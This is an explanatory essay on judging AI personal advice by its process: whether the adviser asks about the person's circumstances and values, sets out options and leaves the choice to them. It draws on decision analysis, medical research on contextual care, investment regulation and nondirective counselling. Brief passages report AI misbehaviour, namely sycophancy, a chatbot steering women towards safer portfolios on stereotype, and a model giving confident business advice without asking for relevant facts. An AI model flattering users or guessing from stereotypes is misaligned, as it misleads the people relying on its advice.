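# Asking about the user's circumstances and values as a sign of good AI advice

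## What does it mean to judge advice by how it is given?

People now ask AI assistants like ChatGPT and Claude for personal advice, such as whether to take a job offer, but they have no good way of checking the reply. One response is to judge the advice by how it is given, that is, by whether the assistant asked about the person's circumstances and values, compared the options, and left the choice to the person. Counsellors and doctors worked out norms of this kind well before chatbots existed.

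Suppose an accountant at a regional hospital gets a job offer from a young software company in another city. The job pays 20% more, and the company wants a reply by Friday. She gives a chatbot the two salaries and asks whether to take the offer, and it tells her to accept.

She cannot look up whether to accept the offer the way she could look up the capital of Australia, because two sensible people with the same offer could rightly choose differently. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use large language models (the systems behind chatbots) for personal questions, describes many of these questions as having no agreed right answer. The outcome will not settle whether she chose well either. If she accepts and is miserable, she still will not know how the year at the hospital would have gone, and the hospital might have closed her department in March.

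The answer also depends on things that only she knows. *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Leqi, 2026) opens with the same question. In its example, the person asking may not have slept well in days, their partner may just have lost a job, a child may be dreading a new school, and accepting may mean selling the family home. The assistant has none of this information unless the person types it or the assistant already has it from earlier conversations.

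An outsider is no better placed, because a researcher who reads the whole exchange sees the question and the reply but not the user's own preference. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) note in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* that chat logs in general have this limit.

### Advice, circumstances and values

From here on, advice means a recommendation about what a particular person should do or think in their own situation. General information is the same for everyone who asks. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. In its example, the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon are information, while a training plan that fits a runner's goals and fitness is guidance. For the accountant, the usual salary for her grade in the new city is information, and a recommendation about whether to move there is advice.

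Both a user's circumstances and her values affect what an AI should recommend. Her circumstances are the facts that matter to the decision, such as money, health, dependants and deadlines. Her values are what she cares about and how she weighs those things against each other. Two accountants with the same savings and family situation may still need different advice, because one would give up a lot of pay to stay near her sister and the other would not.

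Values are also harder to report than circumstances. A person can know her exact bank balance and still be unable to say how much security matters to her. Cheng and colleagues mention research in which people's feelings about how a coin landed reflected what they had already wanted, so the toss helped them notice their preference. Eliciting circumstances or values means asking about them instead of waiting for the person to volunteer them. A clarifying question is one the assistant asks the user, before or alongside its answer, to fill a gap in the request.

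An underspecified question leaves out facts or preferences on which the right answer depends. The accountant's question is badly underspecified, but most of what she left out, such as the make of her car, does no harm. The hospital's plan to cut her post is a decision-changing fact, meaning one that would change which option the adviser should recommend. Litvak and Leqi use a narrower version of this idea in their test scenarios. They mark the facts that a well-fitted answer should use or ask about, and among these, two or three "decision-flip" facts whose absence could make the recommendation unsafe. For somebody who wants to start training for a marathon, available training time is a fact the answer should use or ask about, and a heart condition is also a decision-flip fact.

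### How often people ask

Estimates of how often people ask chatbots for advice depend heavily on what researchers count as advice. Chatterji and colleagues classified a sample of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and put 29% of messages under "Practical Guidance". But more than a third of that category is tutoring, and it also includes how-to questions and brainstorming. Only 1.9% of messages fell under relationships and personal reflection. Applied to the 18 billion messages a week that ChatGPT was handling by July 2025, that share comes to about 340 million a week.

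*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives the count closest to the definition above. Anthropic, which makes Claude, took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left 639,000. An automated classifier then picked out about 38,000 of these, or 6%, in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. Professional and career questions made up 26% of that group, so roughly one conversation in 65 was on a topic like the accountant's. As Anthropic notes, Claude's users are not a representative sample of the public.

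Baek and colleagues found a much lower share, 0.9% of 1.77 million English opening messages in public chat collections, even though they also counted requests for shopping recommendations. Part of the gap may come from the collections. Most of the messages came from WildChat, which leans towards casual and creative use, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*. Part may also come from the filter. Baek and colleagues checked a sample of the messages their first pass had thrown out and found that 0.4 to 1.6% had been wrongly excluded. Since the first pass threw out 1.2 million messages, those rates would put the true share between 1.2 and 2%.

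Surveys count people instead of messages. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots and one in ten use them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, the share who use them for emotional support is one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). Emotional support overlaps with advice but is not the same thing. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) has a closer measure. It found that 45% of participants asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% never did. But it had only 121 participants, and 43% of them used chatbots several times a day, which makes them much heavier users than the public.

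### Process and outcome

Judging advice by its process means looking at how the adviser arrived at it and presented it to the person, given what the adviser knew or could have found out at the time. People can also judge advice by its outcome, meaning how things went for the person who took it.

Judging advice by how it is given can lead to a different verdict from judging it by its outcome. Suppose an adviser learns that the accountant has a year's savings, no dependants and a strong wish to leave hospital finance. The adviser warns her that three in ten companies of this sort fail within a year, and recommends accepting the offer. The company fails in the eighth month. The advice may well have been good despite the bad outcome, since it already took that risk into account. Conversely, a chatbot that tells everyone to accept, whatever their circumstances, will be right about many of them.

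Outcomes can still help us judge advice when there are enough of them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, some of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Three quarters of those people said they followed its advice, and their well-being did not improve. An average over many decisions can show that a kind of advice does little good in general, but it cannot show whether the advice the accountant received was sound. The record of her conversation cannot show this either. Anthropic concedes that transcripts do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead.

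So for a single user making a single decision, the process is most of what can be judged. Cheng and colleagues reason similarly about reliance on AI, though they look at the user's process rather than the adviser's. Where nobody can mark an answer wrong, they examine how far people involve the AI in forming a judgment, up to letting it make the decision for them.

Much of the adviser's process is also hidden. The accountant can see that the chatbot asked about her savings, but not whether her answer affected the recommendation. A process sign is a visible feature of how advice is given (the questions, the options, the tradeoffs, who decides) that people take as evidence of its quality. Most of the problems with the view arise because these visible features may not show how the adviser reached its recommendation.

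### Four claims about a good adviser

The view itself comes down to four claims.

1. A good adviser asks about circumstances. With the accountant, that means finding out how long her savings would last, whether anyone depends on her, and how safe her present job is.
2. A good adviser asks about values: what the extra money is for, what she would miss, how well she lives with risk.
3. A good adviser sets out the options and what each one costs. These include some that her question left out, such as asking the company for another week or for two days at home.
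4. A good adviser leaves the decision with the person. The adviser may still say which way they lean and why.

An assistant can satisfy some of these and fail the rest. It might ask her ten questions and then tell her what to do, or ask nothing and produce a table of pros and cons that would suit any job offer. Cheng and colleagues distinguish two roles that people give an AI when they are choosing what to do. A "decision-maker" makes the choice, while a "strategist" supplies material for a choice that the user makes. The strategist role matches the third and fourth claims, but an AI can fill it without asking the user anything.

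The four claims also leave out things that any sensible person would want from an adviser, such as accuracy and frankness. An adviser who asks all the right questions but gets the pension rules wrong has advised badly, although the user can look up those rules. As for frankness, Anthropic's classifier for sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its advice worse, checked whether Claude was willing to push back, whether it held its position when challenged, and whether its praise was proportionate. An assistant could meet all four claims and do badly on all three checks. Anthropic considers it an open question what good AI guidance looks like, and it names honesty and the user's autonomy as further principles that it has only begun to monitor.

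### Three readings of the view

People who agree that a good adviser asks questions may mean different things, and each claim would need different evidence.

On a causal reading, asking makes the advice better because the person's answer tells the adviser something new, and the adviser improves the recommendation as a result. Asking does not help if the person answers wrongly, or if the adviser has already guessed the answer or ignores it. Experiments could test this by having the same assistant advise on the same cases with and without asking questions, and having someone score the recommendations by a standard that gives no credit for the questions themselves. Researchers can also calculate the value of a particular question from the chance that its answer will change the choice and how much depends on that change.

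On a constitutive reading, asking is part of what good advice is. Imagine an assistant with access to the accountant's email and bank records. It correctly infers her circumstances and values, asks her nothing, and recommends exactly the option she would have reached after a long talk. Someone who holds the constitutive reading will say this advice lacks something, because she had no part in working out what she wants, while someone who thinks asking matters only for its effects will say it lacks nothing. Cheng and colleagues give a reason to take the first view seriously: questions about careers and relationships often need a person to keep revising her beliefs as her life changes, and a confident answer can cut that short. The accountant might reply that she wanted a good decision and got one. Since both sides accept that the recommendation was right, no trial could settle the disagreement,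 and it needs an argument about what an adviser owes the person who asks.

The evidential reading is the most modest. Asking may be a sign of good advice even if it does not improve the advice, and non-experts can see it, much as a patient who cannot assess a diagnosis can notice whether the doctor took a history. Such a sign would be useful because how much people like advice is a poor guide to its quality. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred AI advice that experts had rated lower.

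How strongly asking about a user's circumstances indicates good advice depends on how much more often good advisers ask than bad ones do. Suppose half of all assistants give good advice, and 80% of the good ones ask, compared with 20% of the poor ones. An assistant that asks then has an 80% chance of being good. Now suppose developers learn that users like questions and train for them, so that 70% of the poor assistants ask too. Asking then raises the chance from 50% to only 53%, though the good assistants haven't changed. To show that asking is evidence of good advice, researchers would need a measure of quality that is independent of the questions, and the result would hold only for the assistants in use at the time.

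A single experiment can mix the readings up. Litvak and Leqi had a language model score each reply, giving credit for recognising missing facts and asking about them. Because asking itself earned credit, these scores cannot show that asking helps. They then answered the assistant's questions from an invented user profile and scored the new advice. This second step does bear on the causal reading, but the users were fictional and the judge was another AI model.

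## When does asking about a person's life and values improve the advice?

Asking improves advice when some answer the person might give would change the recommendation. Decision analysis, the mathematical study of choosing under uncertainty, calls the average improvement the value of information. To calculate it, the adviser works out how well the best recommendation they could make now would turn out on average. They then work out the same for the best recommendation they could make after hearing the answer, averaging over the answers the person might give. The value of information is the second result minus the first.

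### A question about circumstances

Suppose the accountant has a partner who would need to find work in the new city, and the adviser thinks the partner has a 70% chance of finding it. The points below are invented, and declining the offer scores zero.

| | Partner can move (70%) | Partner cannot move (30%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | +10 | −15 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

Accepting without knowing whether the partner can move gives an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 points. Declining gives 0, so an adviser who had to answer at once should recommend accepting. An adviser who asks first will recommend accepting if the partner can move and declining if not, which gives an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points. Asking therefore adds 4.5 points on average, because it avoids a 15-point loss 30% of the time.

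Now suppose the couple have lived apart before and wouldn't much mind doing it again, so accepting is worth +2 even if the partner cannot move. Accepting is then the better choice either way, and the average is 7.6 points with or without the question, so asking adds nothing. Whether the partner can move still matters a great deal to her life, but it is no longer a decision-changing fact.

The value of asking also depends on how unsure the adviser is. With the original points, the question is worth only 0.75 points if the adviser is already 95% sure that the partner can move. It is worth most, 6 points, when the chance is 60%, because accepting and declining then look equally good.

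The person may also answer wrongly. The accountant might say that her partner can move only because she hopes it's true. If her answer is right 80% of the time, the question is worth 2.2 points instead of 4.5. If it is right only 60% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because accepting would still be very slightly better even if she said no.

A computer can calculate all this exactly for some tasks. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes Ask2Decide, a test in which an AI agent must plan from incomplete records and can question an operator who has the missing facts. Each decision is set up as an optimisation problem, so a solver can compute how much each missing fact could change the best plan. No solver can do this for the accountant, because the −15 is her own judgement of how bad it would be to live apart.

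### Which questions to ask, and when to stop

Questions take time and patience, so an adviser should ask one only when its value outweighs that burden. *Value of Information* (2026) turns this into a rule for AI agents. At each turn, the agent estimates the value of each question it could ask, subtracts the burden of asking, and picks the question with the highest result. If no result is above zero, the agent stops asking and acts.

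This rule can miss facts that matter only in combination. Suppose that accepting goes badly (−15) only if the partner cannot find work and the accountant's savings are also short, that each of these has an independent 30% chance, and that accepting is otherwise worth +10. If the adviser asks about only one of these and learns that it is a problem, accepting still gives 2.5 points on average, so the adviser would recommend it anyway. Each question is therefore worth nothing by itself, and an agent that values them one at a time will ask neither. Asking both is worth 1.35 points, because the adviser would recommend declining in the 9% of cases in which accepting is a mistake.

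The calculation also covers only the questions the adviser thinks of. Litvak and Leqi point out that an AI model may ask about salary, commute and start date, and never consider that the person might be caring for someone or exhausted.

Good's theorem, named after the statistician I. J. Good, says that if asking a question takes no time, money or effort, hearing the answer before choosing can never make the expected result worse. It assumes that the adviser will draw the right conclusion from the answer and act on it. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* argues that the theorem may be false even under that assumption. It argues that the correct advice is to make what you do depend on the answer to a question, and that gathering information first is rational only when it is a way of doing that.

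An adviser can often follow Ahmed and Salow's advice without asking anything. "Accept if your partner can find work there, and otherwise decline" earns the accountant the full 7 points, since she can find out about her partner herself. This also avoids a round of questions, which matters if the company wants a reply by Friday. But conditional advice works only when it depends on a few facts. Five yes-or-no facts make 32 combinations, too many to give a recommendation for each. The person must also apply the condition honestly, and she may have come for advice because she finds that hard.

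Some questions are worth asking to get permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives an answer positive information value only if it changes what the assistant believes, what the assistant may do, or how good its later options are. Even an assistant that is certain the accountant wants to accept should ask before it emails the company, because her yes authorises the email.

### A question about values

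Questions about values work in the same way, except that the unknown is how the person weighs one good against another. Suppose that the new job scores 8 out of 10 on pay and 3 on free time, while the present job scores 5 on pay and 7 on free time. If the accountant puts a share *w* of the total weight on pay and the rest on free time, the scores are:

- new job: 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*)
- present job: 5*w* + 7(1 − *w*)

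The new job scores higher when 3*w* is greater than 4(1 − *w*), or when *w* is more than 4/7 (about 57%). Someone who puts 80% of the weight on pay should move (7.0 against 5.4), and someone who weighs the two equally should stay (6.0 against 5.5). The adviser only needs to know whether her weight on pay is above or below 57%.

Suppose half of the people in her position put 70% of the weight on pay and the other half put 40%. An adviser who guesses that everyone puts the average weight of 55% on pay will tell them all to stay, which is wrong for the first half. The average score is 5.9. If the adviser asks, the first half move, the second half stay, and the average score rises to 6.35.

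Few people could say that they put 57% of the weight on pay. But choosing between these two jobs means deciding whether to give up 4 points of free time for 3 points of pay, and an adviser can describe that trade in ordinary terms. If the 4 points are two evenings a week and the 3 points are her 20% rise, the adviser can ask whether she would give up the evenings for the rise. Her answer is a prediction about herself and may be wrong, but she will have understood the question.

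Asking about these weights isn't useful if one job is at least as good on everything and better on something. If the new job scored 8 on free time as well as on pay, it would be the better choice whatever she cared about.

Values also determine which circumstances are worth asking about. Asking about the partner's job prospects was worth 4.5 points if she would be miserable living apart and nothing if she would find it tolerable. An adviser may therefore have to ask how she would feel about living apart before knowing whether they matter to the choice.

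### Care that fits the disease but not the patient

Medical researchers have closely studied what happens when doctors don't ask about their patients' lives. *Contextualizing care* (Weiner, 2021) describes a patient, Ms Davis, whose diabetes had got worse. Her doctor raised her insulin dose and referred her for dietary counselling, and the visit met the standard of care in a quality audit. At the next visit her blood sugar was even higher. Another doctor asked why she was having trouble, and learned that her partner of 30 years had had a stroke. She was depressed, caring for her partner took up all her energy, and she no longer took her medicine regularly. That doctor offered respite care, antidepressants and counselling, and her diabetes began to improve.

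Weiner, a physician at the University of Illinois and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), calls the first plan a contextual error. The plan followed the research evidence but was unlikely to work because it did not fit the patient's life. He wants doctors to watch for clues, such as a missed appointment or a remark about losing a job, and to ask about them. He thinks patients should not be expected to know which facts about their lives the doctor needs, just as they are not expected to know which symptoms matter.

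To measure how often doctors make this mistake, Weiner and his collaborators sent actors to 111 doctors between 2007 and 2009. The actors posed as patients and followed scripts that each contained two hints, one about a possible medical complication and one about a possible problem in the patient's life. In one script, a patient with worsening asthma hinted that he had acid reflux and that he could no longer afford his inhaler. The researchers varied which of these problems was real, so a doctor who asked about a hint sometimes found a problem and sometimes found nothing.

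The doctors asked about 63% of the medical hints and 51% of the hints about the patient's life. They gave the right care in 73% of visits with no complication, 38% of visits with a medical one, 22% of visits with a complication in the patient's life, and 9% of visits with both. Doctors usually had to ask to get the plan right, but asking did not guarantee it. The study used only four scripts, each written to give the doctor a chance to go wrong, so these figures don't show how often doctors make mistakes in ordinary practice.

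The mistakes also cost money. Doctors who overlooked the asthma patient's lost job often added drugs, ordered lung tests and referred him to a specialist, when he needed a cheaper version of the same medicine. Across the scripts, doctors who missed such clues ordered more unnecessary tests and treatment, at a median extra cost of $231 a visit, according to *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*. Weiner reports that visits took no more time on average when doctors fitted the plan to the patient's life, because early questions avoided discussion of treatment the patient did not need.

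### Do patients do better?

The actors had no real illness, so they could not show whether patients get better when doctors take account of their lives. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2013), in *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes*, studied real patients at two VA clinics who carried hidden recorders into visits with trainee doctors. The researchers looked for signs of trouble, such as rising blood pressure, and noted whether a cause in the patient's life came out and whether the doctor's plan addressed it. Staff who did not know how the doctor had done then checked medical records for up to nine months. The original problem improved in 71% of the 96 cases where the plan addressed the cause, and in 46% of the 61 cases where it did not.

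That comparison leaves out cases where the doctor did not ask and the patient did not volunteer the cause, because the researchers had no proof that there was one. The study therefore compares doctors who used what they had learned with doctors who ignored it, and it provides little evidence about doctors who never found out. It was also observational, so the doctors may have dealt with the problems that were easiest to fix, and the analysis did not adjust for how hard each problem was.

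Weiner and colleagues also distinguish between talking kindly about a patient's life and acting on it. Earlier studies that tried to link patient-centred conversation to better health had disappointing results, which Weiner and colleagues blame on how the conversations were scored. Under one widely used system, a doctor gets credit for saying sorry about a lost job, even if the doctor never connects it with the patient being unable to afford blood pressure pills.

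A larger study, *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020), found similar figures in 4,496 recorded visits at six VA centres. Problems improved in 73% of cases where the plan fitted the patient's circumstances and 46% where it did not. The clinicians asked about 55% of the warning signs, and found a cause in the patient's life 57% of the times they asked. The other questions, about four in ten, weren't necessarily wasted, because the clinicians could not have known beforehand which ones would find a cause.

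The 2020 study also tested whether feedback on the recordings would change what clinicians did. The share of known causes they dealt with rose from 67% to 72%. Hospital admissions among their patients fell from 19.0% to 16.5%, while emergency visits did not change. The researchers estimate the programme saved $25.2 million and cost about $337,000. But they could randomly assign only four of the six centres to the stages of the programme, and they measured admissions across all of a clinician's patients, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

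*Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial covering 452 visits at two Chicago health centres. Every patient filled in a questionnaire about difficulties in their life. In 177 randomly chosen visits, the computer system showed the clinician the answers, along with warning signs from the medical record. In those visits, clinicians asked about 59% of the warning signs, compared with 50% in the other visits, and dealt with 58% of the known causes, compared with 50%. But 43% of the problems improved when clinicians got the information and 49% when they did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

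The trial was too small to show whether fitting care to patients' lives helps them. If a fitted plan raises the chance of improvement from 46% to 73%, as the 2020 figures suggest, an 8-point rise in fitted plans would raise the share of problems that improve by only about 2 points, which a trial of this size could not detect. The main statistical comparison also adjusted for whether the plan fitted the patient, which excluded the main way the information could have helped. The trial is good evidence that giving clinicians the facts leads them to ask more and adapt their plans more often. The evidence that patients are healthier as a result is still mostly observational.

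The trial also suggests two reasons why knowing the facts may not be enough. Clinicians were less likely to follow up a problem the patient ticked on the questionnaire than one the patient mentioned aloud. Some problems also need help that the clinic may not have. If a patient has no way of getting to appointments, the doctor can do little unless the clinic can offer transport. As in the earlier calculation, an answer helps only if the adviser has another option to recommend.

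Nearly all of this research is about circumstances. Weiner treats a patient's preferences as separate from their circumstances, but many specialists interviewed for *On paper it was a surgical success* had trouble telling the two apart. Trials of decision aids, which help patients compare treatments based on what they care about, are a better source on values.

### Asking as a legal duty

Investment law requires advisers to ask about their customers' circumstances. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest has applied to brokers since June 2020. A broker who recommends an investment to an ordinary customer must have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in the customer's best interest, given their investment profile. The profile includes the customer's age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, aims and experience,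 as well as how long they can invest, how soon they may need the money, and how much risk they will tolerate.

The European Union's 2014 directive on investment services, known as MiFID II, similarly requires a firm to find out about a client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and aims before recommending an investment. The detailed rules under the directive prohibit a firm from making a recommendation without this information, so an adviser cannot offer a best guess, unlike the adviser in the job example. The United Kingdom kept much the same requirements after it left the EU.

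MiFID II also separates the client's ability to bear losses, which is a circumstance, from their tolerance for risk, which is closer to a value. The two can differ, since someone with only three months' savings may enjoy taking risks.

An adviser who does not ask about a person's risk tolerance has to guess it, and the guess may come from a stereotype. In a study described in University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, the chatbot Meta AI steered women towards safer portfolios with fewer stocks. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) reports another study, not yet published, in which an AI model suggested riskier moves for men than for women.

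In the same article, Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, describes telling an AI model that her husband was joining her firm and asking how they should structure the business. The model confidently recommended an S corporation, a form with some tax advantages. After she added more details, it recommended a limited liability company instead. She thinks it would have misled her if she had not known which details to add. This is one person's account, but it illustrates the problem that the investment rules try to solve by making the adviser responsible for finding out the relevant facts.

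Unlike a value-of-information test, the legal duty covers the same broad topics for every client, though for any given client some of the answers will not improve the advice. This is probably sensible when a firm may earn more from some products than others, because if it could choose which facts mattered, it could skip the ones that stood in the way of a sale. A standard profile also gives a regulator something to check afterwards.

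### When asking adds nothing

If one option is best for nearly everyone, the adviser can simply recommend it. The study that Michigan Public describes gives some support for this in personal finance. The researchers had 1,000 adults write requests for advice to an AI model, then simulated a lifetime of following the replies. The model tended to advise people to save more, invest more in the stock market and take less risk as they got older, and the simulated people who followed this advice ended up with more savings. The model did worse on questions such as how to cope with losing a job, where it suggested spending cuts that the researchers thought too harsh and did not tell people to use their emergency savings.

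Asking about someone's life is also pointless when the question is factual. If the accountant asks what notice period her contract gives, the adviser needs the contract, not her feelings about the hospital. But people sometimes ask a factual question when they want advice. Someone who asks "How much notice do I have to give?" may have decided to leave or may still be deciding. The adviser can answer right away and offer to talk about the decision.

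In an emergency, the delay from asking a question can do more harm than the answer does good. An adviser should tell someone who describes crushing chest pain to call an ambulance immediately, before asking about their medical history or what they want from treatment. An emergency call handler still asks whether the patient is breathing, because the answer decides what the caller should do next. Questions about the patient's age and medical history can wait until help is on the way, unless the answers would change what the caller should do.

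## Can an adviser leave the decision entirely to the other person?

An adviser can leave the final decision to the other person but can hardly avoid influencing it. Nondirective counselling, which means helping someone reach their own decision without recommending one, was originally an attempt to remove that influence too. Psychotherapists tried it first, and genetic counsellors adopted it later. Researchers have since studied recordings and transcripts from both professions to see how closely practitioners followed it.

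### Carl Rogers and the client who can find the answer

The American psychologist Carl Rogers set out the method in the 1940s. *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy* (Rogers, 1946) tells counsellors to give up advice, persuasion, interpretation, blame and even reassurance. Instead, they mainly use reflection, putting into words the feeling the client has just expressed without approving or disapproving of it. If the accountant said she would be mad to turn down 20% more, a nondirective counsellor might reply that she feels she ought to want the job. The accountant might agree, or notice that she doesn't want it.

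Rogers also told counsellors not to question or probe. This conflicts with the first two claims about a good adviser, since a counsellor who followed him strictly would never ask the accountant about her savings and would instead wait until she was ready to mention them. Later methods that grew out of his work brought back open questions such as "What would you miss?"

He held back because he thought that nearly everyone can work out, unguided, the steps to a more satisfying life, and that the client is the best judge of which worries to explore and when to stop. He complained that other therapists said they believed this but didn't act on it. He compared them to a mother who believes her adolescent son can run his own life, provided he takes the directions she approves of.

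Rogers's evidence was his clinic's case records and an analysis by his colleague William Snyder, who found that clients tended to move from venting their feelings to insight and then to making positive choices. That sequence does not show that the choices were good, and Rogers did not compare these clients with similar people who had been given advice. The belief is also more plausible for some parts of a decision than for others. The accountant may know better than anyone whether she would miss the hospital, but she cannot learn how much money the software company has left by exploring her feelings.

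Rogers insisted that the method was not "a subtle way of guiding the client while pretending to let him guide himself". But he admitted that his earlier published cases contained traces of subtle directiveness, which he believed he and his colleagues had since dropped.

### Did Rogers steer his own clients?

Behaviourist psychologists had reason to doubt that an adviser can leave the decision entirely to the other person. In a passage quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 19* (2023), B. F. Skinner mentions experiments in which interviewers shaped what people said with very slight rewards and punishments. A warm reply could be such a reward. If a counsellor is a little warmer whenever the client says one sort of thing, the client may come to say it more often, possibly without either of them noticing.

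Charles Truax, a psychologist who had worked with Rogers, tested whether Rogers himself accepted everything a client did equally. His *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966) used recorded excerpts from one long and successful course of therapy. Five clinical psychologists rated nine kinds of client behaviour, such as how much insight the client showed and how closely the client's way of speaking resembled Rogers's. They also rated how much empathy, warmth and direction Rogers gave in return. Equal acceptance would have left the two sets of ratings unrelated, but Rogers responded selectively to five of the nine kinds of behaviour, including insight.

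Truax then checked whether the client had changed as selective rewards would predict. Four of the five kinds of behaviour that Rogers had responded to selectively changed significantly over the therapy, and three of the other four did not. The prediction was therefore right for seven of the nine kinds of behaviour. If each prediction had an even chance of being right, seven or more would be right by luck about 9% of the time.

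The study is weak evidence that Rogers's warmth caused the changes, because it covers only one client and someone who is recovering will show more insight anyway. A therapist may also find it easier to respond with empathy to clear, insightful remarks. The study is better evidence that Rogers's responses were selective, even though he had spent more than a decade trying to avoid this.

### Why genetic counsellors adopted the norm

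Genetic counsellors help families understand inherited conditions and decide what to do about them. The American geneticist Sheldon Reed coined the term "genetic counselling" in 1947 and later described it as social work "without eugenic connotations", according to *Genetic counseling*, a history of the field in Germany. Eugenicists had wanted the state to control who had children, to remove supposed defects from the population. Reed sharply distinguished their concern for the interest of society from the counsellor's concern for the interest of the particular family.

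A counsellor who tells a couple whether to continue a pregnancy comes uncomfortably close to the history of eugenics. Eichinger, Elger and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland*, trace the norm of nondirective counselling to the United States at the end of the 1960s and say it spread internationally in the 1980s. The reasons they mention include the memory of eugenics, the growth of women's rights, and a wish to get away from doctors who decided for their patients. German and Swiss law now requires nondirective counselling for prenatal tests, tests related to family planning, and tests that predict a disease before symptoms appear.

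The profession never agreed on what the norm meant. Chańska and Grunt-Mejer (2022), in *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name*, asked Polish clinical geneticists to define it. Of the 31 who gave a definition, 21 mentioned giving the patient full and true information, and 21 mentioned having no impact on the patient's decision. But the main reason to give someone information is that it might change their decision, so a counsellor can hardly do both.

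### What genetic counsellors did in practice

Michie, Bron and colleagues (1997), in *Nondirectiveness in genetic counseling*, measured how directive counsellors were. They rated transcripts of 131 consultations for advice, expressions of the counsellor's view, and selective reinforcement of what the counselee did, thought or felt. They also asked the counsellors and the counselees how directive the session had been.

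The average consultation contained 5.8 pieces of advice, 5.8 evaluations and 1.7 reinforcing remarks. Half of the counselees who had a decision to make said they felt steered. Julia Hinde, who reported the study for *Times Higher Education*, adds that counsellors were most likely to offer solutions to people of low socio-economic status. These people may have asked for more guidance, or the counsellors may have assumed they needed it.

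The count of advice probably overstates how much the counsellors pushed people on the decision itself, because it includes suggestions such as writing down questions before the next appointment. The counselees' reports of feeling steered are harder to dismiss, although they are subjective, and a person can be steered without feeling it.

### How questions and silences steer

Counsellors who practise motivational interviewing deliberately use questions to steer their clients. The American psychologist William Miller introduced the method in the 1980s for people with drinking problems, and it is now common in health care. It relies on the idea that people are more likely to act on reasons they have voiced themselves, so the counsellor tries to get the client to voice reasons for changing.

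*Motivational Interviewing* describes a technique in which the counsellor asks how important a change is to the person on a scale from zero to ten. If the person says five, the counsellor asks why they did not choose a lower number. Suppose the accountant rates her wish for the new job at six. If the adviser asks "Why not four?", she will talk about the pay and the chance of something new, but if the adviser asks "Why not eight?", she will talk about her sister and the hospital. Both questions are open and sound neutral, yet they will lead her to argue opposite cases.

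*Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analyzes 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia, coding what patients said straight after each kind of remark by the therapist. When the therapist asked about not taking the medicine, patients argued against taking it 58% of the time and for taking it 8% of the time. When the question covered both sides, they argued for the medicine 36% of the time and against it 19%. When the therapist affirmed them or stressed that the choice was theirs, they gave a neutral answer nine times out of ten.

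Part of this is unsurprising, since people who are asked what is wrong with a pill will say what is wrong with it. These figures also cover only the next thing the patient said, which may not predict whether the patient took the medicine. But *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* (2026) found the same pattern in counselling about alcohol and drugs, where questions and reflections aimed at change drew out talk of change, and those aimed at staying the same drew out the opposite. An adviser who wants to avoid swaying the accountant would have to balance the questions, and would still have to put one side first.

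Withholding an opinion does not solve the problem, because the other person may infer one anyway. Several of the 20 geneticists whom Eichinger and colleagues interviewed thought they revealed their opinions through the information they chose, their wording and their facial expressions. One gave parents an opinion outright, reasoning that most would read one into the consultation even if the geneticist had none. If the accountant mentions that she has more or less decided to accept, and the adviser moves on to the next question, she may well take that as agreement.

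An adviser who asks the accountant about both jobs and then stops has clearly steered her less than one who tells her to accept. Advisers actually face that choice, so the difference matters even if, as some critics conclude, nondirective counselling is impossible. Kessler's *Psychological aspects of genetic counseling. VII. Thoughts on directiveness* (1992) instead treats both directive and nondirective counselling as strategies of persuasion, the first aimed at what people do and the second at how they think. On that account, a nondirective counsellor has to justify their influence as much as a directive one does. The justification would be that a person who has thought a choice through is better able to reject the counsellor's view of it.

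### Leaving people alone with a hard choice

In 1946, Rogers quoted a young minister learning his method who asked whether it was right to leave a person helpless when the counsellor might show them the way out. Geneticists in Eichinger and colleagues' study raised the same worry about their own patients. One called the nondirective approach "cruel for the patient", and another said that people were completely overwhelmed when they had to decide whether to end a pregnancy.

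In *Applying and assessing the PEERS model on genetic counseling training in China*, trainees took turns playing patient and professional. As patients, they found guidance crucial to deciding, but as professionals they were reluctant to give any. Real patients often ask for direction, and *Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations* (2024) notes that when midwives and obstetricians depart from the norm of leaving the decision to the patient, they blame these requests at least partly.

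The Chinese trainees also gave a strong reason for keeping some version of the norm. One said that because families get too little support in raising disabled children, counsellors sometimes told them directly what to do, with remarks such as "Why would you like to rear such a child". The counsellor may well have meant this kindly, and may have been right about the lack of support, but the remark still pressures a family to avoid having a disabled child, and the norm existed to prevent such pressure.

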